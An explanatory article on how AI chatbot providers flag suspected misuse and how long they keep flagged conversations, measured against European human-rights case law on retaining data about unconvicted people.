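# How long AI providers may keep user data flagged as possible misuse

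## Flagged conversations, the records they leave, and the proportionality test

Companies that run AI chatbots scan what people type for signs that someone is planning violence, writing malware or otherwise breaking the provider's usage rules. When an automated system finds a likely case, it marks, or "flags", the conversation or the account. A flag often changes how long the company keeps the conversation. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic's help page for ordinary users of its chatbot Claude, the company removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days but may keep flagged ones for up to two years.

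Providers report few of these users to the police, so a company can still hold a conversation two years after flagging it, even though no authority has ever charged the user with anything. European courts have worked for decades on a similar problem, which is when police may justifiably keep files on people no court has convicted, and they use a fixed series of questions to decide. Those questions are hard to apply to an AI provider without knowing what the provider holds and how much a flag proves.

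### From a message to a decision

Suppose Marta is writing a thriller. She asks a chatbot how a man who has just lost his job could find out where his former manager lives, when the manager gets home, and how long the police take to reach a rural house. She does not mention the novel. Earlier in the same conversation, she asked about the side effects of her antidepressant and complained about her own boss by name.

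A user's messages first pass through classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories of misuse. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude and can run several at once during a chat, each tuned to one kind of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If one flags a message, the company can add hidden instructions that steer Claude's reply, or stop the reply. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists tools such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

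The output is a score or a label. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, assigns harmful passages a category and a severity level, then analyses the customer's behaviour over time. Frequent or severe hits raise the result, as do signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to make the model ignore its safety rules. For certain risks, including cyberattacks, Anthropic uses a model to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Marta's three questions might therefore be flagged together even if each scored low on its own.

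The companies then review flagged conversations in different ways. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged conversation along with its context and the user's earlier behaviour, because an automated system can detect a signal but miss the intent behind it. By default, Microsoft has another AI model check a sample of the flagged material. If that model is unavailable or not confident enough, an employee confirms or corrects the flag. Some flags therefore stand without anyone having read the conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a person "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives", though in the business product it announces, that person works for the customer, not Anthropic.

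Suppose a reviewer opens Marta's conversation, reads far enough to see her ask the chatbot to turn the scene into dialogue, and dismisses the flag. A reviewer who stopped earlier might have sent her a warning or banned her. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains that the company considers the severity of a violation and any past violations when it chooses a penalty. Old records therefore affect new decisions, which gives the company a reason to keep them but also means that a mistake in one can do harm more than once.

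According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. Not all of these bans were for misuse, since Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from a country it does not serve. The reversals do not measure how often the company bans accounts by mistake, because fewer than one banned account in 25 led to an appeal.

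The rarest outcome is a referral, in which the provider gives a user's data to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI makes referrals only when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it investigates further before deciding.

### What each step leaves behind

By the end of this process the provider may hold a good deal more than a chat log.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it can reveal |
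|---|---|---|
| Content | The user's prompts and the model's outputs | Anything the user typed, including facts about other people |
| Classifier score | Automated detection | The type of misuse and the strength of the signal |
| Summary | Analysis of the whole account | A model's short version of what the user was doing |
| Reviewer note | Human review | An employee's view of the user's intent |
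| Enforcement record | Warning, ban or appeal | That the provider found a breach, and what the user replied |
| Account identifiers | Registration and use | Who the user is, and which other accounts belong to the same person |
| Training copy | Work on better classifiers | The content again, in a second place |
| Access log | Each opening of a file by staff | Who looked, and when |

The content is the most intimate of these records. Marta's chat includes her medication and the name of her boss, who may never have used the service. Her score reveals almost nothing about her life, but it attaches an accusation to her account. Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years and scores for up to seven, so a score can remain after the chat that produced it has been deleted and nobody can check one against the other.

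A reviewer's note can help the user. If the reviewer dismissed Marta's flag, the note is the proof, and a provider that deleted the note but kept the score would have a record of the suspicion without the record of its dismissal.

Identifiers reveal little by themselves, but they link other records to a person. When OpenAI bans an account, it also bans the user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, which would be hard to do without keeping some data to match against. Business customers can send Anthropic an ID for each of their own users so that Anthropic can trace violations more precisely. Anthropic asks them to hash the IDs first, which scrambles them in a way that is hard to reverse. Hashing hides the user's name, but records from the same user can still be linked.

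Copies of flagged chats used for training are easy to overlook. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use flagged conversations to train models for its trust and safety team. A later wording, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, extends this to users who have opted out of training. A classifier can probably learn from Marta's chat without her name, so a provider could remove her identity from the training copy more easily than from any other. That copy is also the hardest to withdraw. Anthropic tells users that switching off ordinary training does not remove their chats from models it has already trained, and there is no obvious reason classifiers would be different.

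Some of these records exist only because of how a provider built its system. Microsoft stores prompts for human reviewers in a separate database, divided by customer, while its automated review stores no prompts. The access log, by contrast, protects the user. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the company now logs every instance of staff access for some business customers who previously had zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request. Reviewers cannot alter this log, and deleting it early would weaken the protection it gives those customers.

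### From a flag to a conviction

It is tempting to think of everyone in such a database as a suspect. Most of them are some way short of that.

A flag means an automated system found a likely breach of a company's rules. A confirmed violation means the provider has decided the user did break them. The violation need not be a crime, as with the bans for living in the wrong country. Suspicion of a crime requires grounds to believe that someone has committed or is preparing an offence. A charge is a formal accusation by the state, and a conviction is a court's finding of guilt.

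Referrals fit awkwardly into this sequence, because OpenAI bases them on future danger. The company could refer someone who has committed no offence, and it could ban someone for violent content without referring them. It did the latter in June 2025, with the account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the automated system detected the account, human reviewers examined it, and the company closed it without telling the police, since it saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary added that the company would refer the same account today under its revised criteria.

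OpenAI judged the same conversations differently the second time because its threshold had changed. Whether a provider decides that a user should be reported to the police therefore depends partly on company policy at the time, and anyone who reads the file later needs to know which policy applied. The case is also the best argument for keeping records of people whom nobody has charged. OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

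The user's options also change from stage to stage. A person facing a charge learns of it and can mount a defence. Microsoft emails a customer after it has confirmed a threshold of abuse, and OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users when it takes action against them. Marta, whose flag a reviewer dismissed, might never learn that she was flagged.

In its guide to data-protection case law, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) says that authorities limit people's right to private life when they process data about those whose charges were dropped, who received a caution, whom police detained at a station, or who were convicted. All of these people had already had dealings with the police. Marta had not, so there is less reason to keep her data, and the police cases are an imperfect guide to hers.

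### Article 8 and the order of the questions

Two European courts have ruled on data retention. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law, including the data-protection rules that apply directly to companies. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Luxembourg court declared invalid an EU directive on the retention of communications data.

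The European Court of Human Rights first considered the storage of personal data by a public authority in 1987. It starts from Article 8 of the Convention, which gives everyone the right to "respect for his private and family life, his home and his ...". Public authorities may limit that right only under certain conditions, which the judges consider in order. The *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) sets out that order. The Court's registry wrote the guide, and it does not bind the judges.

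An AI provider is not a public authority. States do have some duty to protect private life against other private parties, but how much of the case law applies to companies through that duty is a separate question. To see how the test works, suppose that a state agency held Marta's file.

**Is there an interference?** An interference is an act that limits the right and so needs justification. Storing data can be enough, even if nobody ever opens the file. A European Court of Human Rights factsheet quotes the judgment in *S. and Marper*, a 2008 case about DNA and fingerprints, as saying that later use of stored information "has no bearing on that finding". The judges do consider the context in which the authorities recorded the data, the nature of the records, how the authorities use them and what they could learn from them, so they could treat Marta's records differently. Keeping DNA profiles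 and keeping fingerprints are both interferences, but the Court regards keeping DNA profiles as more intrusive. It also treats information about mental health as highly sensitive, so Marta's remarks about the antidepressant would weigh more than a score alone.

**Does it have a clear legal basis?** A rule must authorise the storage, and people must be able to find that rule and understand roughly when it will affect them. For crime databases, the Court expects detailed rules on how long data are kept, who may use them, whether third parties get access and how the data are destroyed. A Russian surveillance database that recorded a human-rights activist's movements failed this test because it was based on an unpublished ministerial order. Failing this test can end the case without the judges asking whether the storage did any good.

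**Does it serve a legitimate aim?** Article 8 lists the acceptable aims, including public safety, preventing crime and protecting the rights of other people. The Court usually deals with this question briefly. Looking for people who may be planning to attack a former manager would serve a legitimate aim.

**Is it necessary and proportionate?** Most of the argument is about this question. A measure is "necessary" only if it meets a "pressing social need", which the state has to demonstrate, and is proportionate to its aim. Being useful, reasonable or desirable is not enough. For personal data, the Court also asks whether the authorities collected more than they needed, whether the data are accurate and whether they have kept them longer than the purpose requires. The agency would have to explain how a dismissed flag still helps public safety after two years, and the possibility that it might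 be useful one day is a weak justification. It would also have to justify keeping each record separately. If it had banned Marta, keeping an identifier might stop her from opening a new account, but keeping her questions about medication would not.

At this last stage the judges leave states some latitude, called the margin of appreciation. National authorities first assess what is necessary, and the Strasbourg court reviews their assessment. The margin is narrower when a particularly important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake, and wider when European states disagree about the matter or a state has to balance competing rights. There are reasons for both a narrow and a wide margin with flagged conversations, because they can be very intimate but are kept for other people's safety.

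The Court accepts that a state may sometimes legislate for a whole class of cases without examining each one, even if the result is hard on a few individuals. A company could defend a flat two-year retention period for every flagged conversation on that basis. But the Court also looks closely at the choices behind such a rule, and at how well parliament and the national courts examined whether it was needed. When a company sets the period in its own terms, neither parliament nor the courts have examined that question.

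## What providers say they keep, and whether the rules are clear enough

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies, help pages and settings screens of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek) as they stood in February 2026. The details with the most practical effect were often in help pages and in-product notices rather than in the privacy policy. Providers also publish separate documents for consumers and businesses, so someone who uses Claude at home and at work has two sets of retention rules to read.

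### Published periods and their exceptions

Anthropic gives its rules for companies in *How long do you store my organization's data?*. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the retention periods for its API, which other firms use to build its models into their own products. OpenAI divides its rules for ChatGPT among regional privacy policies and help pages. ConductAtlas (2026) has copies of the retention clause for users in countries without a regional version and the deletion clause for business workspaces.

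| Product | Copy dated | Period for flagged data | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Content up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Legal duties, disputes, "as necessary to combat violations" |
| Claude, business and API (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Content up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Legal duties, "as necessary to combat violations" |
| ChatGPT, consumer (ConductAtlas) | March 2026 | None in the retention clause | Legal duties, disputes, "safety and security reasons" |
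| ChatGPT, business (ConductAtlas) | Undated | None in the deletion clause; deleted chats go within 30 days | Legal duties |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | November 2026 | None specific to flags; monitoring logs generally up to 30 days | Legal duties, protecting OpenAI's services or third parties from harm |
| Azure OpenAI, business (Microsoft) | July 2025 | None on the monitoring page, which refers customers to a separate data page | None on the monitoring page |

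For business customers, Anthropic normally deletes API data within 30 days but keeps it longer if a classifier flags something. OpenAI logs nearly all API use for up to 30 days, whether or not anything looks suspicious, and uses an exception to keep a log longer. Going by the stated periods, Anthropic keeps a flagged prompt about 24 times as long as OpenAI does. The actual difference depends on how often OpenAI uses its exception, and the documentation gives no figure for that. For a few OpenAI features, including stored conversations, the monitoring period runs "until deleted" instead of 30 days.

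Information on Google, xAI and Meta is less detailed. According to Christakis, all five providers in the comparison reserve the right to have people read chats, and chats that someone has reviewed can remain for up to three years after the user deletes them. The reviewers include annotators who help to improve the models, so the three-year limit is not specific to suspected misuse. Only Google warned users about reviewers in the chat window. Christakis also cites a 2025 study by Jennifer King and colleagues, which examined the privacy policies of six American developers, including Google and Meta, and found that some keep chat data indefinitely.

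The exceptions matter more than the stated retention periods, because most exceptions have no end date. Anthropic's begins "In all cases", so the company can keep flagged content beyond the two-year limit whenever it thinks it needs the material to combat violations of its usage policy, even minor ones. OpenAI's exception for API logs is somewhat narrower. Longer storage must be "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm", which at least gives outsiders a standard to argue about. But the exception doesn't specify who decides, and a log kept for 31 days or for ten years could meet the standard.

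OpenAI has a separate power, called Safety Retention, over business customers whose content it would otherwise exclude from its monitoring logs. It can end that exclusion for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to "investigate or prevent severe risk activity", and can then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. It must notify the customer in writing beforehand. The word "severe" makes this rule narrower than Anthropic's, but neither rule sets a maximum period. The retention of business data was already in dispute in 2026. OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under zero data retention.

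OpenAI's documents describe the exception for ChatGPT differently. The *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* allows longer storage for "security or legal reasons", while the policy clause that ConductAtlas reproduces for American users also lists "safety". The extra word could matter a good deal when a user describes hurting someone, which raises a safety concern but may not threaten the security of OpenAI's systems. A reader of the FAQ could reasonably conclude that the exception does not cover that chat. Business workspaces have a much narrower exception, for chats that the law requires OpenAI to keep.

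### Deletion and training opt-outs after a flag

Deleting a flagged Claude chat does not shorten the two-year retention period. That period also applies to business users' flagged incognito chats, while Anthropic deletes their other incognito chats within 30 days. OpenAI promises to delete ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, with exceptions, and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* includes a similar reservation about files in custom chatbots and projects.

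Training opt-outs are more confusing. On its consumer help page, Anthropic says that if users switch off the model-improvement setting, it will not use their previous or new chats for future training. That omits the privacy policy's exception for flagged chats, which in the July 2026 wording at ConductAtlas covers AI safety research as well as detection and enforcement. A user who reads only the help page will wrongly conclude that the opt-out covers flagged chats. On the same page, Anthropic also says it will not train future models on chats that users delete, without mentioning flagged chats.

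Removing the user's name does not necessarily make flagged content anonymous. Under an older privacy policy, Anthropic separated flagged content from the user's ID before training on it, but reserved the right to reconnect the two to enforce its rules. According to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic privacy policy*, the September 2026 version still allows this. As long as Anthropic can reverse the separation, the training copy remains a record about a particular person.

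OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, so the conflict does not arise there in the same form.

### Rotaru, M.M. and the meaning of a clear rule

Under the legal-basis step of the Article 8 test, the Court requires a rule to be accessible and foreseeable. People must be able to find and understand it, and it must be precise enough for them to adjust their conduct to it, with professional advice if necessary. When officials act in secret, the rule must also indicate how much discretion they have and how they may use it, because outsiders cannot watch them.

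The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) concerns Aurel Rotaru, who as a student in 1946 wrote to the local prefect to protest against the new communist regime's suppression of free expression. In 1948 a court sentenced him to a year in prison. After the regime fell, Romania offered benefits to people persecuted under it, except those who had engaged in fascist activities. Rotaru sued for the benefits. In its defence the Interior Ministry produced a letter from the intelligence service describing him as a former member of a "legionnaire"-type movement, the Romanian far right of the 1930s.

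Rotaru won the benefits but could not get the file changed. In 1994 a Romanian court agreed that the legionnaire entry was false but refused to order a correction, because the intelligence service was only storing an archive that earlier agencies had compiled. Three years later the head of the service traced the entry to a list from February 1937, when Rotaru was 16, and acknowledged that it probably referred to someone else with the same name. A court then declared the information void. When the Strasbourg court ruled in 2000, the file apparently still contained the entry, with no mention of the ruling that voided it.

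The Strasbourg judges accepted that a 1992 statute allowed the storage, and that its publication in the official gazette made it accessible. They objected that the statute let the service gather and archive information affecting national security without defining what kind of information it could record, about whom, in what circumstances or by what procedure. The statute also set no limit on the age of the information or on how long the service could hold it, and it provided for no supervision. According to the Council of Europe's *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the authorities later corrected Rotaru's file and introduced safeguards for the communist-era archives.

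The second judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of M.M. v. the United Kingdom* (2012), concerned a more ordinary police record. In April 2000 a grandmother in Northern Ireland disappeared with her baby grandson for a day and a half, hoping to stop his mother from taking him to Australia. The boy was unharmed. The prosecutor decided against a trial, and the grandmother accepted a caution for child abduction. A caution is a formal police warning that requires an admission of guilt.

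The police told her in 2003 that the caution would stay on her record until November 2005. They later changed their policy, after a school caretaker murdered two girls in the English town of Soham, and began to keep all cautions involving child victims for life. In 2006 an employer withdrew its offer of a job as a family support worker after the criminal records office confirmed her caution.

The British government relied on the police's general common-law powers, the Data Protection Act and police guidance. The Court accepted that a comprehensive record of cautions might be necessary, but found that the safeguards, taken together, were inadequate. No statute governed how the police in Northern Ireland collected and stored cautions. Under the guidance, the police kept information by default, and central records lasted until the person's hundredth birthday unless the circumstances were exceptional.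 No independent body could review a decision to retain or disclose a caution. Disclosure to employers became automatic in 2008, however minor or old the offence was.

The Court also expects the detailed rules for crime databases to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the data. These safeguards matter more when a system holds more data or more sensitive data. The judges were also concerned that the police had changed the retention period years after the woman accepted the caution.

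Both cases ended at this step, so the Court never ruled on proportionality. A clear rule may still set a retention period that is too long.

### Could Marta work out what happens to her chat?

Marta, the thriller writer from the earlier example, is dealing with a company rather than an intelligence service. She can still measure the provider against the judgments by asking what data it keeps, for how long, who sees it and what triggers its deletion.

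Suppose first that she used an ordinary Claude account. According to the consumer page, Anthropic may keep her prompts, Claude's replies and the classifier scores. The page does not mention a reviewer's note or a summary of her account. It includes the two periods, which is more than the Romanian statute did in Rotaru's case, but not when they start. The two years could run from the message, from the flag or from the day she deletes the chat. If she deleted it a year after the flag, counting from the deletion would let Anthropic keep the data a year longer than counting from the flag.

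Marta has to turn to the privacy policy to learn who may see her chat. In ConductAtlas's comparison with the previous version, the July 2026 policy now lists preventing and investigating usage policy violations among the reasons for sharing data with service providers and business partners. It also lets Anthropic give data to the authorities when it has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, address illegal activity or enforce its own terms. Marta would learn which broad categories of outsiders might receive her chat, but not which employees can open it or who must approve their access. Microsoft is more specific about its own staff. A manager must approve each request for access to flagged prompts on Azure, and for services deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too.

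Anthropic's rule is weakest on what ends the storage. The long retention periods begin when its "automated trust and safety systems" flag a chat "as violating our Usage Policy". The page has no provision for changing them if a reviewer then clears the user. Marta cannot tell whether a dismissed flag still leads to two years of storage and a score kept for seven years.

Marta would also have trouble predicting what happens if Anthropic changes the period. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises each revision and links to earlier versions, which helps with accessibility, but none of its summaries since December 2024 mentions the periods for flagged chats. When the company introduced five-year storage for training data in September 2025, it applied the new period only to chats that users started or resumed after turning the training setting on. Its retention page has no comparable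 rule for flagged chats. If Anthropic extended the period from two years to four, she might be in much the same position as the grandmother with the caution.

Now suppose that Marta used a writing app built on OpenAI's API. OpenAI's documentation is clear that a monitoring log can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. But to find out how long her log is kept and who might read it, she would need to know what the app's developer has agreed with OpenAI. Under one arrangement, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs and doesn't let people read it unless the law requires them to. Under another, called Safety Retention, its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI tells the developer, who is its customer, about such a change, but Marta may not hear of it.

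Both companies would probably meet the accessibility requirement, since publication in an official gazette was enough for Romania, although the contradictions among their pages count against them. The ordinary retention periods are also reasonably foreseeable, but the exceptions are not. Neither company's retention page sets a maximum for an extension, requires a named person or team to approve one, or provides for a later check on whether it is still necessary. These gaps resemble those the Court criticised in Romania and Northern Ireland.

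General data-protection law already forbids the companies to keep personal data for longer than they need, but that does little to help someone predict how long they may keep hers. The companies could argue that the law fills the gaps. The British government could have made a similar argument, because the Data Protection Act applied to the police throughout, but the Court still wanted specific rules.

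Users may also be unable to foresee what will lead to a flag in the first place. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the usage rules of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek as of November 2025. Anthropic's were the most detailed. Google's were harder to assemble because the researchers found a general policy on generative AI but no clearly designated one for Gemini. All five companies prohibited incitement to violence, but most were fairly vague about what that covered. A novelist who reads such a rule may reasonably think it doesn't apply to her.

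### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

Canadian regulators have examined open-ended retention at an AI company, though not in misuse monitoring. On 6 May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). It covered personal information that OpenAI used to develop and deploy GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023.

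The regulators found that OpenAI had released these models without a finalised policy on retaining and deleting personal information, though it had set periods for some categories. It deleted conversations within 30 days after a user closed an account or turned off chat history, with exceptions for purposes such as fraud prevention and legal matters, and it stored conversations used for training for up to three years. It had no schedule for the data it had collected from public websites, which it kept "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models". Canada's federal privacy law, by contrast, recommends guidelines with minimum and maximum retention periods.

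OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings, but during the investigation it adopted a formal retention and deletion policy and a schedule of retention periods for customer data. For web data, it set criteria instead of a fixed period. Once the company no longer needs a dataset for training or reproducibility research, it locks the data away and keeps it only as a historical benchmark. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI also promised to report within six months on the controls that keep such datasets out of model development, and to keep reviewing whether it still needs each one.

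The federal commissioner considered the retention complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", but Quebec's regulator considered it unresolved. Quebec law requires a company to destroy or anonymise personal information once it has served its purpose. OpenAI had argued that users could learn the retention period on request, but the regulator wanted it to tell users specifically, when it collected their data, that it might keep the data for further model development and as a scientific record. Since OpenAI had not done so, the regulator recommended that it anonymise the information once the original purposes had ended.

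Providers use much the same wording for flagged data as "as long as necessary", which the federal commissioner did not accept until OpenAI had added criteria and committed to regular reviews. These findings do not show that OpenAI's misuse logs break Canadian law, and preventing violence is a stronger reason to keep a record than preserving a benchmark. The settlement also suggests that a provider that cannot set a fixed date in advance could instead publish its conditions for keeping a record and periodically check whether they still hold.

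### Would precise rules help abusers?

The best defence of vague terms is that precise ones would help people who want to misuse the service. Suppose a provider checks only the past 30 days of an account's activity for patterns. Someone who knew this could assemble malware by asking for one component at a time and waiting a month between requests. A banned user who knew when the provider would delete the identifiers it kept from the ban could come back the day after.

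This is a good reason to keep detection methods confidential, including the score at which a classifier raises a flag, how weak signals are combined, how far back an account analysis goes and which identifiers link a new account to a banned one. Providers can still describe the system in general terms. Microsoft, for example, tells customers which kinds of behaviour raise their score for potential abuse but doesn't publish the threshold.

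The argument has some force against publishing maximum periods too, but it is weaker there. An abuser could try to wait out a known limit, but if the limit were two years, they would have to stay away that long. Anthropic publishes both of its periods, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable. If some investigations need longer, a provider can announce that extensions are possible and set an outer limit for them without telling a suspect that they are under investigation.

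Secrecy does not explain the other omissions, because attackers gain nothing useful from learning which records exist, when the retention period starts, which team may read the records or who approves an extension. Much the same is true of the rule for dismissed flags, as long as the provider does not disclose how reviewers reach their decisions. In Rotaru, the European Court of Human Rights expected the law to limit what an intelligence service could record and how long it could keep the records, even though such a service has a stronger claim to secrecy than a chatbot company.

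## The rule on unconvicted people, and how far a flagged user resembles them

In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on proportionality in a case about two unconvicted people whose DNA the British police had kept. It left that question open in the cases of Rotaru and the grandmother from Northern Ireland.

### Two arrests in Sheffield

The European Court of Human Rights case *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) concerned two people arrested in 2001. Police arrested S., an 11-year-old boy, in January, and he was charged with attempted robbery. A court acquitted him in June. In March, police arrested Michael Marper, who was in his late thirties and was charged with harassing his partner. The couple got back together, and prosecutors formally dropped the case on the day S. was acquitted.

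The police had taken fingerprints and a cell sample from each of them. The police also held their DNA profiles, which are strings of numbers that laboratories derive from the cells and that can identify a person. Both asked the police to destroy all of this, and the police refused.

Until May 2001, the law required police to destroy such material after an acquittal. Parliament changed the law after public disquiet about two cases, a rape and a murder. Prosecutors had compelling DNA evidence against both suspects but could not use it, because police had collected the suspects' DNA in earlier cases that ended without a conviction. Under the new wording, police "may" keep the material after it has served its purpose. The law set no time limit but restricted the material's use to preventing, detecting, investigating and prosecuting crime. Police guidelines allowed deletion in exceptional cases,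 such as an unlawful arrest or proof beyond doubt that no offence had taken place.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, sided with the police in 2004. Lord Steyn, who gave the lead judgment, doubted that keeping the material interfered with private life. If there was any interference, he thought it was "very modest indeed" and proportionate, for five reasons. The police could use the material only against crime, and it was useless without a print or stain from a crime scene to compare it with. It would not be published, an untrained person could not identify anyone from it, and a larger database brought enormous benefits. Lord Brown called the objections "threadbare", according to the barrister Pitt-Payne in *Marper goes Europe*. Only Baroness Hale was sure that storage was an interference, and she too considered it justified.

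The applicants had suggested that police could decide case by case whose DNA to keep. Lord Steyn answered with Lord Justice Waller's argument from the court below. If the police kept only the DNA of acquitted people they still suspected, those people could fairly complain of stigma, whereas routinely keeping everyone's would imply nothing about anyone.

In Strasbourg the government relied on statistics. By September 2005 the national database held 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the old law. Of these, 8,251, or about one in 22, had later matched traces from crime scenes. The matches were connected with 13,079 offences, including 109 murders and 116 rapes.

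### How storage alone became an interference

The government also argued that keeping the data had no real effect on S. or Marper unless a future match implicated them. The Court rejected this argument under its rule that storage alone is an interference. It usually traces that rule to a Swedish case from 1987, although that case involved more than storage.

Swedish authorities refused Mr Leander a permanent job and dismissed him from a temporary one because a secret police register contained information that supposedly made him a security risk. They would not let him see the information. In *Leander v. Sweden*, the Court held that storing and releasing it while refusing to let him refute it interfered with his private life. The Court nevertheless ruled against him, because it accepted that Sweden needed such checks for national security and was satisfied with the safeguards. Members of parliament,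 including some from the opposition, sat on the police board. Each could veto the release of information, and only the government could overrule a veto. An independent ombudsman also supervised the system.

In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that storing information about a person's private life can interfere with the right to privacy even if the information is never released and causes no harm. Hermann Amann was a businessman who advertised a battery-operated hair remover in magazines. In October 1981 a woman phoned him from the Soviet embassy in Bern to order one. The federal prosecutor's office, which was listening to the embassy's calls, asked the Zürich police to look into Amann and his product. It then filled out a card for its national security index that described him as a contact of the embassy. According to Amann's lawyer, part of the card's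 file number was a code for "espionage established".

The Swiss government argued that the card contained nothing sensitive, that it had never inconvenienced Amann, and that in all probability no outsider had ever consulted it. The Court declined to speculate about any of this. It held that Article 8 applied simply because a public authority had stored data about his private life. In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v Sweden* (2006), the Court also applied Article 8 to information that was already public, because the secret police had systematically collected it and kept it on file.

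Amann's card resembles a flag more closely than a fingerprint does. It came from monitoring a channel, and its code implied something far worse than the facts supported. A Swiss court later found no sign that the authorities had ever thought he was a spy. The Strasbourg judges noted that Switzerland had kept the card after it became clear that nobody was preparing an offence, although Swiss law required it to destroy data that had no further use. But Amann won because the rules on creating and keeping such cards were too vague, so his case does not settle how long a state may keep one.

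### Why Britain lost

In *S. and Marper*, 17 judges unanimously found a violation. They accepted that the police had a legitimate aim and that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime. They also called the government's figures impressive, but the figures did not show whether police needed to keep the data of every unconvicted suspect forever.

The statistics did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many of those convictions had depended on keeping an unconvicted person's sample. In ten of the 18 individual investigations the government described, a suspect's new profile matched an older trace already on the database. Police could have made those matches at the time of the arrest and then deleted the profile. In four cases, profiles from unconvicted suspects matched traces from rape victims up to two years later. These cases support the government better,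 but only for keeping profiles for a couple of years rather than for life.

The judges then compared Britain with other European states that had DNA databases, most of which required the police to delete profiles immediately after an acquittal or within a limited time. Finland allowed one year after an acquittal, Denmark ten and France as many as 25, though a French prosecutor could order earlier deletion. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted adults only if they had been charged with a violent or sexual offence, and then for three years, which a judge could extend by two. England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be alone in keeping the material indefinitely for suspects of any age and any recordable offence, including some offences not punishable by prison. Because of the consensus among the other states, the Court allowed Britain less latitude than it otherwise would have. The judges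 added that a state claiming to be a pioneer in a new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance".

The Court called the power "blanket and indiscriminate". Data could be kept without time limit, regardless of the seriousness of the suspected offence or the age of the suspect, and an acquitted person had little chance of getting it removed. No independent body reviewed whether storage was still justified, based on factors such as the seriousness of the offence, previous arrests and the strength of the suspicion.

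The judges were particularly concerned about stigma. Under the presumption of innocence, officials may not voice suspicion about someone's guilt after an acquittal. The judges conceded that storing a DNA profile is different from doing that. But people like S. would feel that the state did not regard them as innocent if it treated their data like those of convicted people while destroying the data of people it had never suspected. The comparison with people never suspected also answered Lord Justice Waller's argument. If the police merely wanted the largest possible database, volunteers' samples would have been just as useful, yet the law required the police to destroy those on request. The police therefore treated unconvicted suspects worse than other unconvicted people, and the government would have needed weighty reasons to justify that.

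The judges thought storing data after an acquittal could be especially harmful to children because of their development and place in society. They also noted concerns that young people and ethnic minorities were over-represented among the unconvicted people in the database. Pitt-Payne gives the figures that troubled Lord Justice Sedley, who sat on the appeal court in the case. By September 2007 the database included about 40 per cent of black men in Britain, 13 per cent of Asian men and 9 per cent of white men.

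### What the judgment did not forbid

The Court limited its ruling to people the police had suspected but no court had convicted. It left Britain free to take fingerprints and DNA on arrest, did not rule on keeping those of convicted people, and did not require immediate deletion after an acquittal. The judges described the Scottish system, which kept some unconvicted people's DNA for years, as consistent with European recommendations.

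The judges set no maximum period. They criticised the lack of independent review, but the British system failed on several grounds, so it is unclear from the judgment whether a fixed time limit without individual review would have been enough. They also did not decide whether the British rules were clear enough or whether too many people had access to the data.

According to the UKSC Blog's *Case comment R (GC) v the Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, Britain's Supreme Court held by five to two that it could interpret the statutory provision compatibly with Article 8. The court left the details to Parliament, which later replaced the provision. The provision had stated only that police "may" keep the data, so much depended on how they used that permission. Anthropic also uses "may" in its two-year rule for flagged chats, so an outsider cannot tell whether it keeps all of them for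 the full period.

### Did the Court undervalue solving crimes?

Carl Gardner, a lawyer who writes the blog Head of Legal, thought so on the day of the judgment. In his view, the judges had given far too much weight to "abstract, science-fiction concerns" about genetics and too little to the serious offences that DNA can solve. He expected states to feel obliged to decide case by case, which would burden the police, encourage litigation and leave some crimes unsolved. In a later post, he pointed to a rape case that depended on DNA evidence and argued that, after the ruling, a similar case would end without a charge. He granted that identity is disputed only in a minority of rape cases, because most rapists know their victims, but in those cases a missing profile could decide the outcome.

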